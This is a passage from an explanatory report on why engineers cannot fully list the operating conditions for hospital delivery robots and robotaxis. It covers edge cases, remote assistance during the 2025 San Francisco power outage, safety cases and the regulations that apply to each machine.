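Developers also leave out unlikely events to save money and time, and rely on other ways of handling them, such as help from people nearby. Suppose a harmless problem arises once in 100,000 trips and a passing nurse can fix it in five minutes. In the 1.25 million deliveries that Moxi robots had made by January 2026, it would have arisen 12 or 13 times and taken about an hour of nurses' time. Few engineers would spend a month preparing for that. At Waymo's 51,000 driverless rides a day in California, the same problem would arise about every two days, and no hospital staff would be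 nearby to help. Developers of hospital robots therefore have more reason to leave such events out.

Nearby help may be less available than the engineers assume, even where staff have light delivery workloads. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated a hospital whose transporters spent only about a fifth of their time on deliveries when they worked without robots. Under a dispatch rule designed to reduce lateness, 46% of robot missions began when no transporter was idle, compared with 18% when the software chose missions at random. Sending a robot reduces lateness most when the transporters are busy, but the robot then needs one of them to load it. Sending robots only when idle staff could serve them halved the number of calls for help and reduced lateness.

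### Unfamiliar places, combinations and attackers

Successful machines spread to places their developers never studied. Makers of hospital robots sell to hospitals where their engineers have never worked. Waymo maps each district before it carries passengers there, but a map does not record local habits. Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives examples such as families walking to worship on Friday evenings and students running across a busy road from their bus just before class. Another is the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left before the oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

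A surveyor can walk every robot route in a hospital and ask the staff about their habits. People in a city have many more habits, which vary by neighbourhood and date. At any one site, local habits are therefore more likely to leave the list incomplete for a robotaxi than for a hospital robot, although the hospital robot's maker has to repeat the survey in every building.

The growth of combinations also affects the robotaxi much more, because its surroundings take more attributes to describe than a hospital corridor. Faster computers help little. If each new attribute has five values, ten times as much computing power is enough for only about 1.4 more attributes (5^1.4 ≈ 10).

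Engineers can still know some things about every combination without examining each one. If a cart's motor cannot drive it faster than 76 cm per second on a level floor, no arrangement of beds and visitors will make it go faster. The growing number of combinations is a problem for properties that depend on the combination, such as whether it is safe to stop.

Attackers, unlike other sources of surprise, can choose the conditions that the machine meets. Marron and colleagues expect criminals, hackers and foreign bodies to look for vulnerabilities, which they define as what developers did not prepare for. That definition leaves out flaws that developers know about but have not fixed, which attackers also use. Engineers cannot predict what an attacker will do from a table of frequencies, and when they close one gap, the attacker can look for another.

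In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Cones were familiar objects, but the cars could not deal with one on the bonnet. Anyone on the street can try something similar. A hospital robot meets fewer strangers, but people who work beside it every day can also interfere with it, as the Danish porters did when they locked robots in rooms. Both machines may be equally likely to face this threat, but a hijacked car could do far more harm.

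### Listed but still unexpected

Marron and colleagues count a thing as unexpected when a system has no representation of it, or has one but fails to connect the thing to it. A thing on the list can therefore still be unexpected.

Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data did not include rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow. "People" would be on any engineer's list, and the system was designed to detect them. If "people in yellow raincoats" had also been on the list, the engineers would have known which examples to collect, but they would still have had to train the system on those examples and check that the training worked.

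Marron and colleagues also discuss objects that fit no category. Software that can record an object only as a member of a class may put such an object in the wrong class or drop it altogether. They describe an alternative from database research, in which the software records an object's properties whether or not it knows the class. A car designed this way could track "something upright, 1.2 metres tall, moving towards the kerb" and brake for it, which would make gaps in the list less dangerous even though the list would still be incomplete.

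### Ordinary things in new combinations

Koopman defines an edge case as anything that is missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the real world. If a company collects its data only on routes that avoid construction zones, a high-visibility vest is an edge case for its cars.

Training data can be incomplete in several ways. Data from dry days and wet days may leave out roads that are still damp after rain. Ice may be unlike anything in the data. Other events can happen in the conditions the company sampled but are too rare to have turned up. Koopman compares these to a lottery jackpot with odds of one in 292 million. A sample of a million tickets has only about a 0.3% chance of including a winner.

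An edge case can also consist entirely of familiar things. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian has a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

A list of objects would describe both scenes as a person, a pole and a stop sign. The important difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A high-visibility jacket and nearby roadworks are useful clues, but the roadworks may be hidden around a corner. An up-to-date map of permanent signs would also help. A hospital robot has a similar problem with a bed beside a wall. It can pass a parked bed, but it should wait if a porter has a hand on the rail and is about to push.

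Koopman goes further and says that, unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by a self-driving car is by definition an edge case. One objection is that, under this definition, nothing could count as evidence against the theory, and nobody could identify an edge case until after the mistake. Koopman expects some readers to object, and thinks their real disagreement is about whether companies can improve the training.

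A more basic problem is that some mistakes do not come from missing data. Wiesbrock explains that recognition software works statistically and will always make some errors. Research suggests that people can always find images that fool it, such as a picture of a panda that it labels a gibbon. One error in 10,000 ordinary images may not mean anything was missing from the training data. Other mistakes come from rules, as when Waymo cars moved off to make room for stopped school buses.

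Koopman's definition is still useful without that last step, because engineers can check it by counting training examples. If the training data contain three examples of hand-held stop signs, more will probably help, but if the car still fails with 30,000, the cause is probably something else. Extra training for Waymo's cars in Austin did not stop them from passing school buses. Koopman speculates that bad behaviour is harder to correct with end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system goes from sensor data to driving decisions.

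### How people respond to the robot

A survey done before a robot arrives cannot record how people react to it. Porters in the Danish basement sabotaged the robots, for example, but no survey before 2016 could have found this because the robots had not yet arrived.

Drivers seem to behave differently around robotaxis. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for the human-driven cars. The difference was similar among cars travelling at similar speeds.

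Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or they may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that it brakes reliably. Waymo cars also leave more space in front, which could encourage drivers to cut in regardless of who or what is driving. The study does not show that the traffic around Waymo cars is more dangerous. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of them, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%. In most cases, the driver cutting in also appears to have been going faster than the Waymo car, so the gap would have been growing.

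Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars allow at least two metres of extra space for these manoeuvres. But larger gaps could encourage more drivers to cut in, and engineers would then have to measure again the behaviour that the recommendation was based on.

People also keep learning. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), online participants in simulated driving repeatedly chose whether to yield to or pass an autonomous car programmed to influence human drivers. The influence worked only in the short term. By the end, participants passed the car more often, and this change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout.

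Pedestrians may learn in a similar way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a physical vehicle in which a version of chicken explained how pedestrians behaved. In this game, each side wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither does. If a car always gives way, pedestrians have little reason to wait. Engineers who survey a crossing before robotaxis arrive may record people waiting for a gap in traffic, and a year later find people stepping out in front of the cars.

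Pedestrians often help small delivery robots. Researchers walked alongside some of these robots for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) and found that people consistently had to give way, while the robots rarely moved aside. A few people opened the lids of robots parked outside restaurants. The University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver* describes a window cleaner who paused work to let a robot pass and tapped it with a foot when it slowed down.

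When people step aside for a delivery robot, engineers can easily overlook this help because the robot completes its journey. But cooperative bystanders are then one of the robot's operating conditions, and a hospital patient with a drip stand may be unable to step aside.

A robot can also create its own obstacles. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. They describe how a robot's sudden stop can make the people around it stop too, because they cannot tell whether it is waiting for them. This may leave the robot surrounded by stationary people. Harel and colleagues point out that a vehicle that repeats its path very precisely can also cause unexpected wear to the floor.

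A trial reveals people's first reactions, but a two-week trial cannot show what they will have learned after a year.

### Closing off a hospital

The list might be complete if the hospital kept people away from the robots. North Bristol NHS Trust's *Automated Guided Vehicle System* describes robots that follow virtual tracks in areas used mainly by staff. Some new Danish hospitals are designed with robot floors that people cannot enter.

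The US Department of Veterans Affairs sets strict rules in its *AGV and AMR System Design Manual* (2023), which covers automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. Each robot must follow a marked path and stay within half an inch (13 mm) of it. It may not steer around a bed or a person, so staff have to keep the path clear. The lifts it uses may not carry patients or visitors, and they open into lobbies that people can enter only with a key or an ID card.

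These rules prevent some real problems. At St Olavs, the robots originally had priority over everyone else in the lifts. A nurse told researchers about having to get out in the basement with a patient from recovery and wait for a robot to finish with the lift. Separate lifts for the robots would prevent this.

The manual restricts robots to areas where patients would not normally be, but designers must still assume that patients could be in most accessible parts of the building. The robots' lifts must have enough room to avoid trapping a person inside, even though the lobbies are locked. If a robot stops because it has touched something, it must stay there until staff find out what happened.

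Separation also makes the robot less useful. A robot that cannot steer around a bed has to wait for somebody to move the bed, and somebody must carry the medicines from the locked lobby to the patient. Engineers could probably write a nearly complete list for a locked service floor, with entries for maintenance workers, fires, leaks and dropped loads, but they could not do the same for a ward without keeping out the people the robot serves.

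### Keeping a car on mapped streets

A robotaxi company can map every lane and sign in its district and forbid its cars to leave. It can also exclude bad weather, fast roads and anything else its ODD does not mention. These limits shorten the list, and the map can be nearly complete for things that rarely move.

However, keeping a car within a district does not control what else enters the district. Marron and colleagues show a 2011 television image from Japan of drivers turning round as a tsunami approached. Even a perfect map of those roads would not have included the tsunami. More ordinary events, such as a foot race, Halloween or the first day of school, also change conditions on a mapped street.

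Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is weaker evidence that lists are incomplete, because closed lanes were a known condition. But knowing both the road and the type of problem may not be enough to prevent a repeat. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes again days after a software update meant to stop them from doing so.

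A city would have to fence the road and keep everyone else out to control a robotaxi's surroundings as tightly as a hospital controls a locked service floor. London's driverless trains work roughly this way, but a robotaxi has to share the street with other people.

### Listing types instead of things

Engineers may need to list only categories of things. To avoid driving over a fire hose, a car may only need to detect a "long, thin object on the road". ESHA's guide words take this approach. Harper and Caleb-Solly hope to help analysts show that they have considered every category, even if nobody can show that they have identified every instance.

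This works when the same response is safe for everything of that type. A slow hospital cart can stop for almost any object in a quiet corridor, so it seldom needs to identify the object. On a freeway, a car should not brake hard for a plastic bag, but it may have to for a concrete block of the same size. The car cannot choose the right response from the type "object in the road" alone, so the engineers have to divide the type further.

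Dividing types by shape or size would not distinguish the two stop signs. Engineers would have to add the relation between the person and the pole, and similar relations for other objects. Listing types is therefore more useful for the hospital robot, except in places such as lift doorways and emergency routes, where stopping can be dangerous.

### Relying on general knowledge

A machine with broad knowledge may not need a complete list. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) argues that a system with a robust model of the world can extrapolate from it to make sensible decisions in new situations. People often do this. The drivers in Japan did not need tsunami training to know they should turn round. General-purpose AI models have learned from far more text and images than any driving company could collect on the road, and they can describe a tsunami and recommend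 getting away from it.

This is a good reason to expect better responses to unlisted conditions. Koopman's statement that machine learning "has no common sense" seems too sweeping for such models. His narrower point in the same article, that machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases, is more convincing. A model that can describe a tsunami may still fail to recognise one through a wet camera.

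Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of it. This looked odd, so Koopman slowed down. The dog was straining against a cable lead that Koopman could not see. A self-driving car could have a detailed model of dogs and leads and still drive between the person and the dog. To avoid this, it would have to detect that the dog's posture was unusual and slow down before identifying the cause.

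The argument in *Framing Relevance* also depends on the model being robust, which a company would need to show. In one of the paper's examples, a system that reasons from its beliefs does worse than a simpler automatic one. General knowledge also lacks local facts, such as which ward closed this morning. General knowledge can make the machine safer when the list is incomplete, but the engineers still have to find out how well it works in conditions they did not think to test.

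### Which gaps more effort would close

None of the five reasons is a mathematical proof that a list must be incomplete. A list for a small, closed site might be complete, but the people who wrote it could not be certain of that. The table separates gaps that exist mainly because of cost from those that would remain with an unlimited budget.

| Gap | Why it exists | What more effort would do |
|---|---|---|
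| Things not yet invented | In principle: nobody can list a particular invention before it exists | Deal with each one sooner after it appears |
| Unlikely events left out on purpose | Cost | Close the gap for any event somebody has thought of |
| Places nobody studied | Mostly cost | Close most of the gap in a hospital, less of it in a city |
| Untested combinations | Cost, but beyond any realistic budget | Cover more small groups of conditions |
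| New attacks | In principle: attackers can respond to each defence | Close known weaknesses and make attacks harder |
| Listed things the machine fails to recognise | Partly cost; some errors will remain | Reduce errors, if the new training works |
| Behaviour that changes because of the robot | In principle before deployment; cost afterwards | Reveal changes through trials and continued observation |

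Extra effort would probably reveal a larger share of the missing conditions in a hospital than in a city, because hospital staff already know many of them. A robotaxi company can also learn from residents, police and road crews, but it would have to keep asking across a whole city.

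## Deciding whether to operate with an incomplete list

No company can list every operating condition before putting a robotaxi on a public street, so it has to decide which gaps to accept. That decision depends on what happens when the machine encounters a condition that isn't on the list. Designers can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) or change the surroundings. They can also build the machine to detect that it has left its ODD, stop safely, or ask a person for help.

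### Narrowing the ODD

The simplest safeguard is to keep the machine away from places, times of day or weather that it handles badly. A company can do this within hours because it only has to change a map or a rule, and it can keep working on the problem in the meantime. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in November 2026 but went on testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel.

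The company loses some trips and makes others longer, and it may only move the risk elsewhere. Suppose a 10 km freeway route produces two serious events per million kilometres, or 20 per million trips. If the alternative is 14 km of city streets with one event per million kilometres, switching to it reduces the total to 14 per million trips. If the streets produce 1.5 events per million kilometres, the total rises to 21.

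Narrowing also fails when conditions change faster than the company responds. A storm flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). By then, several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

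Some conditions are easy to predict. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo could have kept most of its cars out of the area that evening, but it would have had to turn away passengers when many people wanted a ride.

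### Changing the surroundings

A hospital can connect its robots to the lifts and automatic doors, reserve routes for them and mark places where they can wait. These changes remove difficult conditions that the robots would otherwise have to handle. The hospital pays for the equipment and its upkeep, and staff lose some lift time and floor space.

Each connection also adds something that can fail. A robot that opens a fire door by radio is stuck when the link drops. In many buildings, a fire alarm sends the lifts to a set floor and stops them taking calls. A robot inside a lift at that moment needs an instruction to leave it and clear the lobby, or it may block people leaving the building. Reserved routes depend on behaviour too, as the Danish hospital found when its robots kept leaving their painted lanes.

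A city can help a robotaxi company by telling it which areas to avoid. In March 2026, San Francisco's fire and emergency departments recommended linking their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software. At a public hearing, a Waymo manager would not commit to doing this, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

California has since made a similar link compulsory. Local emergency officials can now declare a zone off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This helps only if an official has time to send the message, and a car in gridlock may be unable to leave even if it receives the instruction immediately.

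### Detecting that the machine has left its ODD

ODD monitoring means comparing the current conditions with the permitted ones while the machine is running. Checking the time or the position on a map is easy, but ice and deep water are much harder to detect.

The machine's own condition also matters, since a dirty sensor reduces what a car can handle even if the street has not changed. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) reviews a design that deals with this through a "restricted operational domain". Health monitors report which parts are working poorly, and software calculates the resulting limits. Another monitor checks whether the car is within those limits, and a supervisor program selects the response, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

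Nolte and colleagues argue that a car needs two kinds of response. It should adapt its ordinary decisions to its remaining abilities, for example by avoiding lane changes when a side sensor is working poorly. These decisions can take seconds, so the car may also need a separate backup layer that corrects critical errors much faster, which adds hardware, software and testing.

False alarms are the other main problem. Suppose a robotaxi leaves its ODD once in every 10,000 minutes of driving, or about once a week if it drives around the clock. Its monitor catches 95% of these exits and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 minutes inside the ODD. It will then raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would average about one false alarm per minute.

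The company can make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real cases. No sensitivity setting helps with a condition that the monitor classifies with high confidence as something familiar, such as a hose that looks like a seam in the tarmac.

### General reactions to unlisted conditions

Marron and colleagues suggest giving machines rules that use abstract ideas, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers would define separately which sensor readings count as "not understood" and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle on a factory floor might stop at once. A hospital robot could usually stop at once too, but not in a lift doorway or in the way of a resuscitation team.

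They also suggest that a machine should sometimes copy others. If a car's lane is empty and the next one holds a long queue, the empty lane is probably blocked and the car should join the queue. This rule might have kept Waymo's cars out of some closed freeway lanes. But copying others would have been wrong in Austin, where five other vehicles drove past the school bus that a Waymo car had stopped for.

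Another suggestion is that a machine should keep track of its failed attempts. With such a record, the German research robot that kept calling a lift after the doors had opened could have checked the doors again or requested help. A machine could also investigate an unknown object, for example by nudging a cardboard box to see whether it is empty. That might suit a slow cart in a service corridor, but not a car or a robot beside a patient.

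The great advantage of these rules is that they can cover conditions nobody listed. But each rule needs a trigger, so a machine that misinterprets the scene without detecting any uncertainty will not slow down. Rules can also conflict, for example when a machine should slow down but needs speed to get away from danger. Marron and colleagues present the rules as design principles and report no tests of how well they work.

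AI models that reason about a scene may provide a better trigger. In December 2025 Waymo described a system in which a fast component processes sensor data while a slower vision-and-language model interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, the sensors may show a free lane beside a burning vehicle ahead, but the slower model can recognise the danger and favour another route.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, introduced in October 2025, produces a short explanation of cause and effect as it plans a path. On difficult cases, its planning was up to 12% more accurate than a comparable model's without reasoning. It ran in 99 milliseconds in a test car, fast enough for driving.

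These results make it more plausible that a car could respond sensibly to something its engineers never listed. They do not show how often it would, because the difficult cases came from situations somebody had already recorded. NVIDIA also had to train the model to make its explanations agree with its driving, so a sensible explanation is not enough to show that the car will drive sensibly.

### Reaching a minimal risk condition

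When the machine cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the state's rules, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify how low the risk must be or mention the risk of blocking an ambulance.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for a minimum standard for this reason in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. On the SAE's automation scale, a level 4 system must deal with its own failures within its ODD, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live lane when a human driver would not, and waits for a remote assistant to reply, arguably belongs in level 3, which would be a problem for a company whose cars have no driver to take over.

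The danger of stopping depends on where the machine stops. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 105 metres from 105 km/h. If a robotaxi has stopped just beyond a bend, the driver may see it too late to have that distance. A porter pushing a bed at walking pace can stop for a stationary delivery robot within a few metres.

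| | Car stopped in a traffic lane | Robot stopped in a ward corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger at first | A vehicle hits it from behind | Somebody walks into it |
| Main danger later | It blocks an ambulance or a fire engine | It blocks a bed or a resuscitation team |
| Who can move it | Remote staff, a recovery crew or firefighters | Nearby staff, if they can release its brakes |
| Effect on its load | A passenger may get out into traffic | A medicine may arrive late |
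| Better place to stop | Kerb, car park or quiet side street | Marked recess or charging bay |

A hospital delivery robot should usually stop immediately, then move to a recess when the way is clear. A car in traffic should usually keep moving slowly until it reaches the kerb. Both rules have exceptions. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 was pulling over to get out of traffic, so after a collision a car needs good evidence that nobody is underneath it before it moves.

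Each safe stop also delays passengers and holds up traffic, and someone may have to collect the machine. If engineers make the machine stop whenever there is any doubt, these problems will happen more often and more people will have to get around it.

### Asking a person

California's draft distinguishes a remote assistant, who advises a car or gives it a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes it. The distinction matters because an assistant may know where a car should go and still be unable to drive it there.

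Koopman argues that safe remote assistance has four requirements:

- **The car knows when to ask.** This is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
- **The assistant understands the scene.** A live picture may not be enough. The assistant may need to see that the car passed a "road closed" sign 400 metres back, or that a person now out of view fell near the wheels.
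- **The assistant has enough time and control.** It may take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and company rules may prevent the assistant from moving the car.
- **The company limits the assistant's errors.** If an assistant wrongly reports that a light is green, the car cannot be expected to work out the truth before it enters the junction. Training, qualifications and monitoring have to keep such mistakes rare.

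The list works well for slower problems, such as a blocked road or an unclear signal. Koopman writes that every robotaxi incident in the news is in a real sense a failure of one of the four items, but this seems too broad. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, no remote assistant could reply in time, and better braking would help more than improving the request for help.

A hospital can meet some of the requirements more easily because a nurse standing beside the robot can see the whole corridor, although the nurse may be busy.

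### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. The company eventually suspended its service.

A dark traffic light was a listed condition. Waymo's cars treat one as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and they waited for replies.

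Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some accounts refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they are evidently counting stops, since one car could have several and Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If all the stoppages had happened at dark signals, roughly one crossing in five would have involved a long stop. The true share is probably lower, because some cars must have been stuck behind others.

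Waymo cars also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KQED adds that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

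Koopman's requirements partly explain this. The cars did request help, but too often. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted them to the fleet's current size. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests.

The clearest failures were late replies and limited control over the cars. A fire department official told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even after firefighters get through to them. Smith also suggests that the cars may have rejected some of the advice. It is harder to judge whether the assistants understood the scenes or made mistakes, because Waymo has not published a record of their answers. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who saw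 only one car's surroundings might not have known which car to move first.

The four requirements apply to one car and one helper, but the outage was mainly a capacity problem. Suppose 20 helpers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At ten requests a minute, almost no car waits. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes.

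Koopman raises this problem separately and recommends planning for a surge in staff. Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to KQED. It is unclear how many of the 70 work at once. The company said it had since improved staffing for major incidents but would not say by how much.

Cars with the same software also tend to fail together, as Koopman tells Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Even if 98% of 1,000 cars handle an emergency correctly, the other 20 could each block a junction.

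A large drill would be the best test. American airports must hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, and Koopman proposes something similar for robotaxis in San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes his view that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network and leave remote assistants unable to reach any car.

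### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk remains after all these safeguards, and someone has to decide whether it is low enough. Under ISO 21448, the company first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, which might be that the car causes no more harm than human drivers on the same roads. The company then sets a validation target, which is the amount and kind of evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion.

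European Union rules from 2022 give an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with 95% confidence. A fleet of 4,000 cars working 12 hours a day would take 625 days to accumulate those hours, so nobody can obtain this evidence before release. The company has to combine tests, simulation and data on less serious events instead.

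The main objection is that the calculation assumes a complete list of hazards. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that if the engineers have left some out, their safety targets are wrong, and the machine will be less reliable than it needs to be. Simulation may not reveal the error, because the simulator may be unable to produce the missing hazards.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the machine is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A hospital might claim that its robot will not obstruct a resuscitation team because the switchboard alerts the robot, which then moves to a recess. The evidence would include timed drills and tests of the radio link. A reviewer can then look for weak steps, such as the robot being in a lift and out of radio contact when the call comes.

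A safety case makes the reasoning visible, unlike a single risk figure. But the company writes the argument and has a strong interest in its conclusion. It can present excellent evidence for every claim it makes and still omit a crucial one. UL 4600 addresses this with long lists of things to consider, independent assessment and monitoring after release, which make omissions less likely but cannot rule them out.

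Harper and Caleb-Solly prefer the argument that the company has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test in British health and safety law. The company must show, for example, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, or that no better practicable method existed. Its work is judged against what a competent safety engineer would have done, so the argument fails if such an engineer could plausibly have identified a hazard that the company missed.

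British courts require a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a sensor at a blind corner costs a hospital £2,000 a year and prevents one injury, valued at £50,000, every 50 years. The benefit is worth £1,000 a year, so the sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the hospital may still have to install the sensor.

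This argument does not require an estimate of total risk, but it has other problems. Harper and Caleb-Solly accept that in unrestricted surroundings a company may be unable to show that it searched for hazards as thoroughly as it could. They also accept that a company could do everything practicable and still be left with too much risk, and they leave it to legislators to decide how much is too much.

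A risk limit and a test of practicability work better together than either does alone. The limit keeps a machine out of service if it is still too dangerous after every practicable improvement, and the test requires a company to make cheap repairs even after it has met the limit.

### What the rules require

California's rules, approved on 28 April 2026 and phased in since, are the most specific about operating conditions. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to declare its ODD and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves in areas outside it. The company must also identify restricted conditions, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, and describe what the car does when it encounters one. Local authorities must receive a description of the ODD and a list of the roads and hours of operation.

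The company must also submit a description of its safety case, which the state may show to outside experts. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the state must find no "unreasonable risk" before granting a deployment permit but does not define the term. The rules also require at least 50,000 test miles for each stage of testing an ordinary car. This is weak evidence on its own, since 50,000 miles without a crash supports only a claim of fewer than one crash per 17,000 miles.

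Several rules address the failures seen in the power outage. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and report immobilised cars. The state can also limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, so it can narrow an ODD without ending the service.

The position elsewhere is less settled, and several of these rules were due to change during 2026.

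| Rule | What it requires about operating conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The car detects when it is leaving its ODD and asks the driver to take over; if the driver does not respond, it brings itself to a stop | In force since 2021, for automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads |
| UN draft on automated driving systems | A safety case, a safety management system and monitoring in service | A working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote in June; it could not take effect before about January 2027 |
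| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The maker defines the ODD, and the car recognises its limits and reaches a minimal risk condition | In force since 2022, originally with a limit of 1,500 cars of each type a year; the European Commission planned to relax the limit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Each authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which the car may drive itself; cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | The government planned passenger pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027 |

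No equivalent rule requires a declared ODD for hospital delivery robots. ISO 13482 is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The 2014 edition remains current until the new edition is published.

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply to new machines from 20 January 2027, so hospitals can keep the robots they already have. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. A delivery robot on a ward will need these devices. Where relevant, the machine must also warn a supervisor about unforeseen or dangerous situations. The supervisor may stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position, but only if they can see the area, directly or through cameras.

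That last condition could be hard to meet in a hospital, where a robot may stop in a lift with no camera. The regulation also does not ensure that a supervisor is free to respond, so a hospital that buys a compliant robot still has to decide who will answer its calls, including at night.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer could be a regulator, an insurer or a hospital manager choosing a robot. The questions below apply to both machines.

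| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What does the ODD allow, what does it exclude, and what happens with anything it does not mention? | The full ODD, including the default rule and every exception |
| Who looked for missing conditions, and how? | Hazard tables from at least two methods, with contributions from people such as firefighters, porters and night staff |
| How does the machine detect each limit of its ODD? | A sensor or message for each limit, with measured rates of missed cases and false alarms |
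| What does it do when it does not recognise something? | Tests with objects and events that the developers kept out of its training |
| Where will it stop, and how quickly can someone move it? | A map of stopping places and timed removals, including some with a flat battery |
| How many requests for help can staff answer at once? | A drill in which most of the fleet asks together, with the longest waiting times as well as the average |
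| What happens if the helper is wrong or out of contact? | Audited error rates for helpers, and tests with the network switched off |
| How much risk remains, and who accepted it? | The acceptance criterion, the calculation and its allowance for unlisted conditions |
| Which safety measures did the company reject? | A record of each measure's cost and expected benefit, with the reason for rejecting it |
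| What would make the company stop operating? | Written limits, a named person with authority to stop the service, and records of how long earlier pauses took |
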